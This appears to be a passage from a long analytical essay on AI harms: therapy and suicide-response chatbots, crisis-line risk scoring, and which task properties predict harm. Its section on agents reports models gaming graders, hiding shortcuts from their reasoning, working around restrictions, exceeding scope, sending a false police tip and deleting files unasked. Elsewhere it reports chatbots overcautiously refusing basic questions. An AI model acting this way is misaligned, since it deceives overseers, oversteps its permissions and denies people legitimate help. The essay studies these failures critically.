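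Staff also monitored Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The trial didn't test what would happen if a company sold Therabot without those staff.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating what a therapy chatbot adds. The researchers recruited 185 adults online and analyzed data from the 147 who completed the first questionnaires. For three weeks, one group used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small practical steps. Another group talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third had no chatbot.

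On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the third group, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire, on anxiety or on wellbeing. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, although the researchers had predicted that ChatMind would do better. ChatGPT users were more likely to finish all nine sessions (62%, compared with 39% of ChatMind users).

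With around 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for either chatbot. The researchers also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and didn't require a diagnosis, so the participants weren't patients. Still, the result raises doubts about laws such as Nevada's that regulate chatbots by their purpose, since nobody has shown that ChatMind is more effective or more dangerous than ChatGPT.

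The review *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pools the results of ten trials with 1,301 participants. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pools 15 studies and separates chatbots that follow a script from those that use a language model. The table shows improvements, measured in standard deviations, with the plausible range in brackets.

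| Review | Type of chatbot | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Cognitive behavioural therapy | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Du and colleagues | Rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues | Language model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

An effect of 0.40 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user has about a 61% chance of being less depressed than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. That is a worthwhile gain for such a cheap treatment. But eight of the ten chatbots in Yuan and colleagues' review selected prewritten replies, so the result is weak evidence about current products. For language models, the plausible range in the last row runs from a large harm to a very large benefit.

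The gains may not last either. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 18 trials in which the benefits peaked at about eight weeks and had largely disappeared three months later.

There is reasonable evidence that some chatbots relieve depression for a while, but little sign that the older ones help with anxiety. This is enough to reject the claim that software can't do therapeutic work at all, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can replace a therapist. Eight of the ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' review, for example, compared the chatbot with a book or a waiting list.

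### Tessa's diet advice

The US National Eating Disorders Association offered the public a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had built it to deliver a prepared programme about body image, and in a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, it reduced their worries about weight and shape. In May 2023, as the association was preparing to close its human helpline, users reported that Tessa was advising them to count calories, eat fewer than they burned and weigh themselves every week. The association took it offline.

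The company that ran Tessa had added a generative AI feature that answered questions. The association said it had not approved the change, while the company said its contract covered it. The public therefore used a chatbot that could generate its own replies, although the trial had tested a version limited to replies its designers had written.

Tessa's advice was dangerous because of who was asking for it. The advice wasn't cold or unkind, and a doctor might say much the same to a patient with obesity. But a human volunteer on an eating disorder helpline would know that dieting put nearly every caller at risk, and Tessa's new feature either lacked that information or failed to use it. Limiting Tessa to factual questions about food and weight would not have helped, because those were the questions it answered badly.

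### When reassurance gets in the way

Other failures come from too much comfort. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the therapist asks the patient to relive the trauma in detail. The patient has to keep the memory in mind long enough to learn that the distress is bearable, so a therapist who soothes her halfway through interrupts the treatment.

Suhas and colleagues tested four models on 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions. In one, a client relives a car crash, shaking and unable to move. The reference reply only asks the client to rate the distress. Qwen 3.5 told the client that they were safe in the room and should breathe slowly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave a similar reply, then suggested emergency services or a crisis line. In 49 cases Gemini treated a memory as a live emergency, and it told a client recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions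 of the police at the scene.

Three AI judges found that nearly all the replies acknowledged the client's distress, but the models differed widely in therapeutic appropriateness. In the 175 scenarios just short of a crisis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.90 out of 1 on this measure, while the other three models scored between 0.48 and 0.62. Scores were lower when the client was at imminent risk, but the test included only six such scenarios.

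Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to reassure people and refer them to help. If they are right, this is harm from misalignment, because the training uses sounding safe in an ordinary conversation as a proxy for being good for the person, and in exposure therapy a reply can sound safe without being good for the client. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare a model with and without the training. They also used AI judges instead of clinicians to score the replies, and the judges applied very different standards for good therapy. The strictest gave an average of 0.52 for appropriateness and the most lenient 0.90. The strictest tended to rate the replies as exposure therapy, while the most lenient rated them as ordinary supportive conversation.

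A second experiment shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a failure. The researchers took 29 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy on everyday subjects such as housework, and added a sentence in which the client mentioned thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet usually still completed the exercise, but judges flagged an added safety message in 31% of cases, up from 0.7%. Suhas and colleagues count this as interference with the therapy, though many therapists would think it negligent not to ask about the self-harm. GPT-OSS-20B had a clearer problem, leaving nearly 30% of these exercises unfinished and sometimes stopping mid-sentence.

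### Replies to suicidal messages

Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a study, published in August 2025, that tested 29 chatbots. Twenty-four were meant for mental health and five were general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers sent them suicidal messages and judged whether they intervened properly. They rated none adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. When a user wrote "I think I will do it", one chatbot replied, "It's great to see that you're determined!"

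In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed this test and ten other studies. They conclude that chatbots are safe and effective in suicide care mainly when clinicians have shaped the design. Some evidence supports this. For example, a purpose-built tool improved care in emergency departments. But most of the 29 chatbots that fell short were sold for mental health, so buyers can't assume that a chatbot sold for that purpose is safe.

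*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, in which 13 clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how likely a direct answer was to help someone harm themselves. The researchers then put each question to three chatbots 100 times. The table shows how often the models, which dated from late 2024, gave a direct answer.

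| Clinicians' rating of the risk | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused the most dangerous questions every time, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. They were inconsistent on the questions in between. Part of this comes down to where companies draw the line. A question about which methods are most lethal could come from a nursing student or from someone planning to die, and companies can reasonably differ on how many students they will turn away to avoid helping one suicidal person die. Gemini's low figures suggest that Google put much more weight on that risk.

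A different threshold can't explain all of it, though. ChatGPT often declined to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, a request clinicians considered low-risk, yet it answered most of the high-risk questions. No sensible way of weighing the two errors would produce that combination. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner had a similar fault, appearing less reliably when a patient was in more danger.

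*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, released up to September 2025. Five models each answered 2,044 messages from public datasets three times. About 40% of the messages suggested some kind of crisis. An AI judge graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness helped write. The table shows the share of replies graded 1.

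| Model | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | Acute anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| llama-4-scout | 2.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| grok-4-fast | 6.4% | 17.5% | 0% |

The last column is the most useful for this debate. Someone in the middle of a panic attack is in as emotional a state as anyone in the test, yet none of the 2,655 replies to such messages received the lowest grade. Harmful replies were concentrated where a bad answer could encourage people to injure themselves or tell them how. When Grok failed, it typically opened with a caution and then gave detailed instructions. These results suggest that the danger in emotional conversations depends more on what the reply could lead to than on how upset the person is.

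The models also differed on the same messages. Grok's rate of harmful replies about self-harm was nearly 15 times that of gpt-5-nano. A law that bans or permits emotional support as a category would treat the two alike. The exact rates call for some caution because gpt-4o-mini, one of the five models tested, also graded the replies. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it gave its own replies the lowest average grade.

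Most of those low grades went to replies that weren't dangerous. GPT-4o-mini often told suicidal users that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, then advised them to see a professional. Such replies are unlikely to cause direct harm, but someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may take them as a rejection.

### Too warm, badly judged or simply wrong

Some of these failures are gaps in knowledge. In the test of 29 chatbots, 23 suggested emergency care, and 18 of those first gave a number for another country. In McBain's study, ChatGPT kept referring people to an old hotline number instead of 988, the current US line. Phone numbers are objective information, and a company could fix these errors with a directory and the user's location.

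Other failures do come from the way models handle emotion. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of possible replies to suicidal people with experts' ratings. According to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, all three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to the experts than trained mental health professionals usually do, ChatGPT-4o did about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as untrained school staff.

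*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the models consistently overrated replies that sounded warm, even when experts thought them clinically wrong. This is the best support in these tests for the worry about giving AI emotional tasks. This bias resembles the sycophancy that results when companies train models on users' approval.

Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the US charity Crisis Text Line, write that newer models respond much better to explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, but that people often only hint at them, which is harder to handle. For example, someone might say they have lost their job and then ask about tall bridges. In one study, chatbots handled such messages badly at least 20% of the time. They do worse still when the hints are spread over a long conversation. Most tests use a single message, but the lawsuits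 over deaths concern months of messages.

Chatbots can also be too cautious, and some have refused to answer the question "What is suicide?" A chatbot that treated every mention of a bridge as a sign of suicide risk would identify more people in danger, but it would also mistake many tourists for people at risk.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested a scoring guide called VERA-MH, which clinicians used to rate simulated conversations about suicide. Their agreement was 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70 for reliable ratings, and an AI judge mostly agreed with them. This suggests there is at least a partial standard for judging this kind of emotional work, which weakens the argument that nobody could tell when a chatbot was getting it wrong.

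But agreement that a reply is good doesn't show that it helps. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users to see whether their risk of suicide rose or fell. Tests commonly give credit for mentioning a crisis line. In one set of interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none reported calling the line the chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion upsetting. If companies train their models to mention hotlines because tests reward it, they may be raising test scores without helping users more.

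### Scoring people in a crisis

Crisis lines, staffed mostly by trained volunteers, can also use AI to assess risk. When more people are waiting than counsellors can answer, software can scan their first messages and move those who seem to be in most danger to the front of the queue. It can then keep scoring the conversation and alert a supervisor. This looks like the objective part of an emotional service, because the software produces a number and doesn't comfort anyone.

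Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, studied 3,309 chats with suicidal people on an Israeli service called Sahar. In 312 of them (9.4%), staff had decided that the person might attempt suicide within hours or days. The model worked in three steps:

1. Experts compiled lists of phrases for 38 themes, such as loneliness, self-harm and having a specific plan.
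2. The software counted how often phrases from each list appeared in a chat.
3. A statistical model weighted the counts to estimate the chance that the chat was one of the urgent ones.

The system flagged about half of the urgent chats, and a little under half of the chats it flagged were urgent. It would score a random urgent chat higher than a random non-urgent one about 69% of the time, a rate similar to that of the pretrial risk scores courts use.

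A specific plan was the strongest sign of urgency. Chats that mentioned depression or emotional pain were less likely to be urgent, probably because people who have been miserable for a long time describe it at length, while someone in immediate danger says what they are about to do. A system that ranked chats by how sad people sounded would therefore often put the wrong person first.

Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, similarly used a model to predict which Crisis Text Line conversations would end with a request for emergency services, as 206 of 2,358 test cases (9%) did. The most useful signs were mentions of lethal means, mentions of drugs or overdose, and the person writing more than the counsellor. The model predicted about as well from the first three-quarters of a conversation as from the whole, which could give a supervisor some warning. But the test compared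 these emergencies only with people who had suicidal thoughts and no plan, means or timeframe. It left out the people in between, whom a counsellor would find hardest to judge.

Both models have the same weakness as a bail score trained on arrests. They predict what staff decided, because nobody knows who would have attempted suicide if staff had done nothing. Their numerical scores are therefore checked against human judgements. On the Israeli line, volunteers normally call a supervisor when someone discloses a suicide plan, so the model may partly have learned the hotline's procedure. If counsellors tend to overlook danger in people who joke about it, a model trained on their decisions will tend to overlook it too.

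### How often a flag is right

A much better model would still raise many false alarms, because imminent danger is uncommon even among people who contact a crisis line. Suppose that a model has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who are in danger, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90% of those who are not. If p is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is:

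0.9 × p / [0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)]

The table applies this to 10,000 people on a crisis line, where 9 in 100 are in danger, and to 10,000 users of a general chatbot, where the figure might be 1 in 1,000.

| | Crisis line | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger | 900 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 810 | 9 |
| Missed | 90 | 1 |
| Wrongly flagged | 910 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 0.9% |

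The model is equally accurate in both settings, but nearly half of its flags are right on the crisis line, while on the chatbot it raises 111 false alarms for every correct flag. The phrase "90% accurate" could badly mislead a company that bought a model with an excellent record on a crisis line and used it to monitor a homework assistant.

Whether these figures are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the flagged person only moves up the queue, a false alarm makes someone else wait a few more minutes. That person may give up, but most people would probably accept several such errors to reach one person in time. If a flag prompts a chatbot to ask whether the user is safe, 111 unnecessary questions may also be acceptable.

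### When a false alarm means police

On the Israeli line, the urgent label meant that staff had involved the police or a child protection service. Crisis lines elsewhere also sometimes send emergency services without the caller's consent. A false alarm can therefore send police to someone who only wanted to talk. The visit might end with an apology or a forced hospital stay, and in the United States officers have sometimes injured or killed the person they came to check on. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of hospitalisation among the reasons people in crisis avoid asking for help, so an unwanted visit may discourage that person, and anyone who hears about it, from contacting a crisis line in future.

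On the crisis line in the example, the model raises 910 false alarms and 810 correct ones. By the threshold formula, sending police to everyone it flags makes sense if the service believes that missing someone in danger is at least 1.12 times as bad as a needless visit. For the general chatbot, missing someone would have to be at least 111 times as bad.

Many people would say that a death is far more than 111 times as bad as a frightening evening. But most people in danger would survive without a visit, and a visit won't save everyone who would otherwise die. The formula assumes that acting on a correct flag prevents the harm. A risk score can't show whether it does, for the same reason that a bail score can't show whether jail would change what a defendant does. A young man who has had violent encounters with the police may be at high risk, and sending the police may also make things worse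 for him.

Low and colleagues accept that prediction alone doesn't settle whether to use such a model. They suggest weighing its benefits against the harm that emergency visits can do, which may vary between groups. They point out that a missed flag is less serious while the person is still talking to a counsellor. This is a good reason for software on a crisis line to alert a human and do nothing else. A social media company that used the same model would have no counsellor in the conversation, so missed flags and false alarms would both be worse.

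It is therefore not clear that the emotional part of the service is the part to keep from AI. A chatbot that kept callers company in the queue might say something clumsy, but a scoring system could send armed officers to the wrong house. That risk is one argument for Illinois's ban on therapists using AI to detect mental states, although the ban may also remove a safeguard.

### Selling lessons from a crisis

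The most public dispute about AI and crisis lines was over data sharing rather than a wrong prediction. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had been giving data from its users' conversations to Loris.ai, a for-profit company that the charity had founded and partly owned. Loris made software to help customer service staff deal with difficult conversations. The charity said it had removed all personal details and that users had agreed to its terms of service. After several days of criticism, it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had received.

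The consent was weak, because a teenager who texts a helpline at two in the morning isn't going to read several pages of terms. Few people would expect messages they sent in a crisis to help a company handle customer complaints. Defenders could argue that nobody was identified, and that income from the company might have paid for more counsellors. But removing names doesn't answer someone who objects to what the messages were used for.

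Low and colleagues used the same charity's conversations, also with personal details removed, to study how to recognise suicide risk. Many people who would be angry about Loris would probably accept that research. The data are equally intimate in both cases, so they must object to the purpose and to who profits. The charity's leaders made value judgements about both without any help from software.

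## Which property of a task best predicts harm

The table compares ten systems from medicine, courts, welfare, companionship and therapy. The ratings are rough judgements based on what each system was for, and a reasonable person could rate several of them a step higher or lower.

| System | Emotional | Value-laden | Harm found | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in Sweden | Low | Low | None so far | – |
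| Program choosing patients for extra care | Low | Medium | Black patients had to be sicker to qualify | Predicted cost instead of need |
| UK liver transplant score | Low | High | Younger patients lost priority | Counted only five years of benefit |
| COMPAS | Low | High | More false alarms for Black defendants | Unequal arrest rates, no agreed test of fairness |
| Robodebt | Low | Low | Hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts | Averaged income, officials who carried on regardless |
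| Dutch childcare benefit model | Low | Medium | Discriminatory investigations | Nationality as an input, then a harsh repayment rule |
| Companion apps | High | Medium | Guilt-tripping of users who tried to leave | Probably the pursuit of engagement |
| Chatbot advice on personal conflicts | High | High | Users less willing to make amends | Probably training on users' approval |
| Tessa, after its update | High | Low | Diet tips for people with eating disorders | A feature the trial hadn't tested |
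| Therabot | High | Low | Little; staff corrected 13 replies | – |

How emotional a task was did not predict harm among these systems. Three of the four systems with highly emotional tasks did notable harm, as did five of the six with unemotional tasks. How value-laden a task was predicted harm better. All six systems whose tasks were rated medium or high on this measure did harm, compared with two of the four rated low.

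This pattern is weak. If the two fairly harmless systems were placed in the table at random, both would be among the four low-rated ones 13% of the time (4/10 × 3/9). Someone could also rate breast screening as medium, because it trades off false alarms against missed cancers. The comparison would then be six out of seven against two out of three. The table also counts each system once, regardless of how much damage it did, and Robodebt, which rates low on both properties, did some of the worst.

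A longer table built the same way wouldn't settle the question. Most of these systems are well known because a reporter, a court or a researcher found something wrong with them, while thousands of ordinary programs that work properly get no attention. Nobody knows how many conversations or decisions most of the listed systems have handled. The harms also differ in kind, and there is no obvious way to weigh an apology that was never made against an unlawful debt.

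The last column looks more promising. In at least five of the eight harmful cases, the system relied on a proxy (cost, arrests, averaged income, engagement or approval) that differed from what people cared about. But nearly every system uses a proxy, including harmless ones, so predicting harm from proxy use alone would have flagged almost all of them.

### Misbehaviour in technical work

Recent evidence from AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using software tools, shows that harm also occurs in technical tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so it does not require feelings or disputed values. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published 19 cases of models taking unauthorised actions, most of them from May or June and discovered or disclosed months later. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and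 internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, worked around restrictions and took other unintended actions on real websites, with little real-world impact. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety report that describes a small training run in which signs of shortcut-taking rose by 26%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its written reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

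Other tests support the same conclusion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in one cybersecurity challenge, the model had to retrieve a particular piece of data and went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about a fifth. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and the usual safeguards were off, so the rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary use.

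Clear scoring may even contribute to the problem. In one OpenAI case, an automated grader marked some of the misbehaving agent's answers as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to recur.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that honest attempts at a task pass 40% of the time and that a shortcut passes whenever the grader misses it. Training will favour shortcuts if the grader misses 60% of them, and honest work if it misses only 20%. But on a harder task, where honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, even a grader that misses 20% of shortcuts will favour them. A task with a right answer is therefore safe to train on only if the grader catches enough shortcuts for the task's difficulty.

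These cases show that misalignment can cause harm even when a task is neither emotional nor value-laden. Those two properties could still make a difference, since nobody seems to have searched emotional conversations with the same models as thoroughly. Agents can also change files and websites, while a chatbot can only talk, so the power to act might explain the incidents better than any property of the task.

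### Were these value judgements after all?

Someone who would keep AI out of tasks involving value judgements could reply that the agents' tasks did involve them. The agents were given a goal and broke unwritten limits, such as not spending a stranger's money, and those limits express values.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing while it was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. This seems like a failure of values, since anyone with decent values would have known not to send the tip.

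But hardly anyone thinks the model should have sent the tip, so the case involves a value without the disagreement that makes a task value-laden. A defender of the theory could widen the definition of "value-laden" to cover any task in which some value is at stake. Every harmful task would then count, because people call a result harmful only when it damages something they care about. Weather forecasts would count too, because people's safety can depend on them. No result could count against the theory, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which systems to worry about.

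Supporters of limiting AI to objective tasks could also reclassify a task after it causes harm. Robodebt caused a great deal of distress, so they could call it an emotional system, although nobody would have called dividing annual incomes by 26 an emotional task beforehand. The proxy explanation has the same problem, because after any failure an investigator can find some difference between what the system measured and what people wanted.

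To test the theory that more value-laden tasks do more harm, researchers would need to rate how value-laden tasks are before anyone knows how they turned out. For example, a panel would probably have given a low rating to inventing tasks on web pages. If many low-rated tasks then did as much harm as high-rated ones, that would count against the theory.

The reply is still right in a narrower sense, since some tasks depend on far more unwritten limits than others. "Add up this column" depends on very few, while "find this information online" depends on dozens. Raters could list those limits in advance and count how many the instructions leave out. That count would measure a third property, how much the instructions leave unsaid, which has little to do with whether people disagree.

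### Other possible predictors

Being able to check the results, the usual defence of objective tasks, helps only if someone does the checking soon. Anyone with the right payslips could have shown that a Robodebt calculation was wrong. Forlini reports that of the four June incidents OpenAI disclosed in October, the company learned of three only in August or September. A better predictor of harm than checkability might be how long it takes for news of a mistake to reach someone who can stop the system. Even this measure would have failed with Robodebt, because officials who could have stopped it already knew it was probably unlawful.

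Users' vulnerability seems to predict how severe a harm will be better than it predicts whether a system will misbehave. Tessa's diet tips were dangerous mainly because of who received them. Vulnerability is also a property of the user, and a company often can't tell who that is. The ban on emotional tasks is a crude substitute for identifying vulnerable users, since many people seeking comfort are vulnerable, but so are many people who claim benefits.

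Whether people can undo a mistake also affects severity. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, describes reports from several developers that a model had deleted files and whole databases without permission. A developer with a recent backup could recover in an afternoon, but one without a backup could lose the business. So reversibility depends partly on precautions unrelated to the task. Some harm can be only partly reversed. After Robodebt, the government could refund the money but could not bring back the two young men who had killed themselves.

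A right to appeal is a weak safeguard if few people use it. On the figures alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. If 1,000 of those refusals were wrong, appeals would correct fewer than 2% of them. A regulator should probably ask what share of errors get corrected rather than whether people can appeal. This question hardly applies to companion chatbots, because their users have received no decision to appeal.

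The remaining candidate is whether the operator gains from the harmful behaviour. Companion apps that made money from engagement used guilt to keep people talking, while a wellness companion in the same audit didn't. An insurer saves money when it ends care too early, and a government collects money when people pay debts they don't owe. But OpenAI gained nothing from agents that broke into systems, so operator gain can't explain how every harm starts.

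Profit may better explain how long a harm lasts. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days because users could see the flattery and it embarrassed the company. Robodebt ran for four years; the people it harmed had trouble objecting, and the government expected to save money. These cases suggest that the most worrying systems are those whose mistakes stay hidden from anyone with both the power and a reason to stop them. That guess fits Robodebt, the companion apps and some of the agents, but, like the ratings in the table, it was made after the outcomes were known.

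### What incident databases can show

One way to improve on ten hand-picked cases is to use a database with thousands. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started developing in 2018. The database records publicly documented allegations of harm without determining whether each one is true, according to its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

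Such records can show that a kind of failure happens, and companies can use them to learn about mistakes that others have made. They are much worse at showing which kinds of task are riskier.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why. Before a harm enters a database, somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report then has to be picked up for the database and judged to be within scope. The biases of these six filters multiply. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply has an 80% chance of passing each filter, while an unfair credit score has a 40% chance. Of 1,000 harms of each kind, about 262 chatbot replies and 4 credit scores would reach the database, so the chatbot replies would look about 64 times as common.

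It is unclear whether incident databases overstate or understate the harm from emotional tasks. A lawsuit over a teenager's death gets worldwide coverage, but *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and other slow harms seldom produce an event that anyone reports. Databases may therefore exaggerate the share of emotional harms that are dramatic and miss most of the rest. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

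Counting incidents is also a problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each event one record, however many victims it had, so Robodebt and a single false police tip would each count once. The paper also warns that its counts depend on who publishes.

Severity scores help only a little in comparing the harm from emotional and unemotional tasks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that the tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, which gives 30 ratings per incident. The ratings put harms in order, but a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so a researcher can't simply add up the ratings for each kind of task and compare the totals.

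The most serious gap is in data on exposure, meaning how much AI is used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that a doubling of reported harms could mean worse systems, better reporting or twice as much use. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In health care, the right denominator isn't obvious. It could be the number of model outputs, clinician decisions made with AI's help, or patient visits involving AI, and each would give a different rate.

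Few cases have published figures that show how much the choice of property matters. One is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes searches for instances where Claude got into outsiders' systems without permission.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those in the widest search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
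| Those flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Cybersecurity tests in the first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |

The first rate makes the behaviour look about 2,500 times rarer than the last. Someone comparing technical work with therapy could make either look safer by choosing what to count.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would start with systems in use and then look for harm, instead of starting with known harms. It could work like this:

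1. Researchers draw a random sample of new deployments from the records of companies, hospitals and public agencies, before results are available. They include plenty of emotional tasks with few disputed values, such as breathing exercises, and plenty of unemotional tasks with many, such as bail scores. Otherwise the two properties would be hard to separate.
2. Panels rate every task from a plain description that leaves out the maker's name and any news about the product. One panel rates how emotional the tasks are and another how value-laden. Separate panels keep one rating from colouring the other. Further panels rate the rival predictors, such as how quickly someone would notice a mistake.
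3. Operators report how many people used each system, how often, and how many mistakes staff caught before they did damage.
4. Investigators follow a random sample of users and other affected people for at least a year, including people who never complained. Where possible, they compare them with similar people who didn't have the system.
5. Assessors who haven't seen the ratings score the severity of each harm. The researchers report how many people suffered each level of harm and avoid combining the levels into one figure.
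6. The researchers publish in advance which results would count against each theory. They then check which ratings best predict harm in deployments they had set aside.

The study would have to be large. If 10% of unemotional deployments and 20% of emotional ones cause serious harm, a study with 100 of each would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 200 of each.

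Hidden factors could still mislead them. If value-laden systems turned out to do harm at twice the rate of others, the reason might be that governments tend to use them on poor people. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests a standard check, where RR is the ratio between the two rates:

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 2, poverty would have to be linked to both value-laden systems and harm by a factor of at least about 3.4 to explain the whole difference. That is possible but demanding, and the researchers could measure poverty directly.

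Unreported harm is harder to deal with. Suppose a benefits system has 20 reported harms per 1,000 users, and up to half of all its harms go unreported. The true figure is then between 20 and 40. If a companion app has 10 reported harms per 1,000 users but up to 80% of all its harms go unreported, its true figure is between 10 and 50. The ranges overlap, so nobody could say which was worse, and the study would need to follow people who hadn't complained.

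The biggest obstacle to such a study is probably legal. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies avoid cataloguing harms because people who sue them could obtain the records. Legislators could protect information that companies give to the study, much as confidential reporting systems do in aviation. Victims might reasonably object if that made it harder to win compensation, so the protection should leave them free to use evidence from other sources.

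### The three rules on six systems

Until someone runs that study, regulators have to choose a rule without it. The table applies each one to six of the systems.

| System | The split | No value judgements | Stakes and tested results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Permits | Permits | Permits, after a trial |
| Extra-care program | Permits; misses the bias | Restricts | Forbids if the test measures illness; permits if it measures cost |
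| COMPAS | Permits; misses the dispute over fairness | Forbids | Depends on how bad a false alarm is |
| Robodebt | Permits; misses the false debts | Permits; misses the false debts | Forbids if someone checks a sample against payslips |
| Companion apps | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids manipulative ones; may miss slow harms |
| Tessa | Forbids, including the version that helped | Permits; misses the diet advice | Permits the original; forbids the update if someone retests it |

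Separating objective from emotional tasks would have stopped two of the five harmful systems, but it would also have forbidden the original Tessa, which had worked in a trial. The rule against value judgements would have stopped two others, and neither rule would have stopped Robodebt. Judging uses by their stakes and results could have stopped up to four of the five, but nearly every entry in that column is conditional, and it's easy to name the right test once a failure is public.

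A rule that separates objective tasks from emotional ones is the easiest to apply, since it takes little more than reading a product description. It is probably the easiest to evade too, because a company can simply rewrite that description. The rule also doesn't fit a general chatbot that helps with both chemistry and heartbreak.

The rule against value judgements takes more work to apply because it requires a panel. One panel could cover all bail scores, but advice chatbots would be much harder to cover because the amount of disagreement changes with every question.

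Testing takes the most money and patience. A small agency might protect more people with a crude ban it can enforce than with a testing scheme it can't afford. It could also focus on uses where a mistake would be severe and hard to notice, and allow breathing exercises with very little scrutiny.

Even a well-funded testing scheme would have missed some of the agent incidents, because they happened during tests. The split between objective and emotional tasks and the rule against value judgements would both have permitted the work, because it was neither emotional nor much disputed. A regulator that requires tests would also have to set conditions for running them. Forlini reports that OpenAI now blocks its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.
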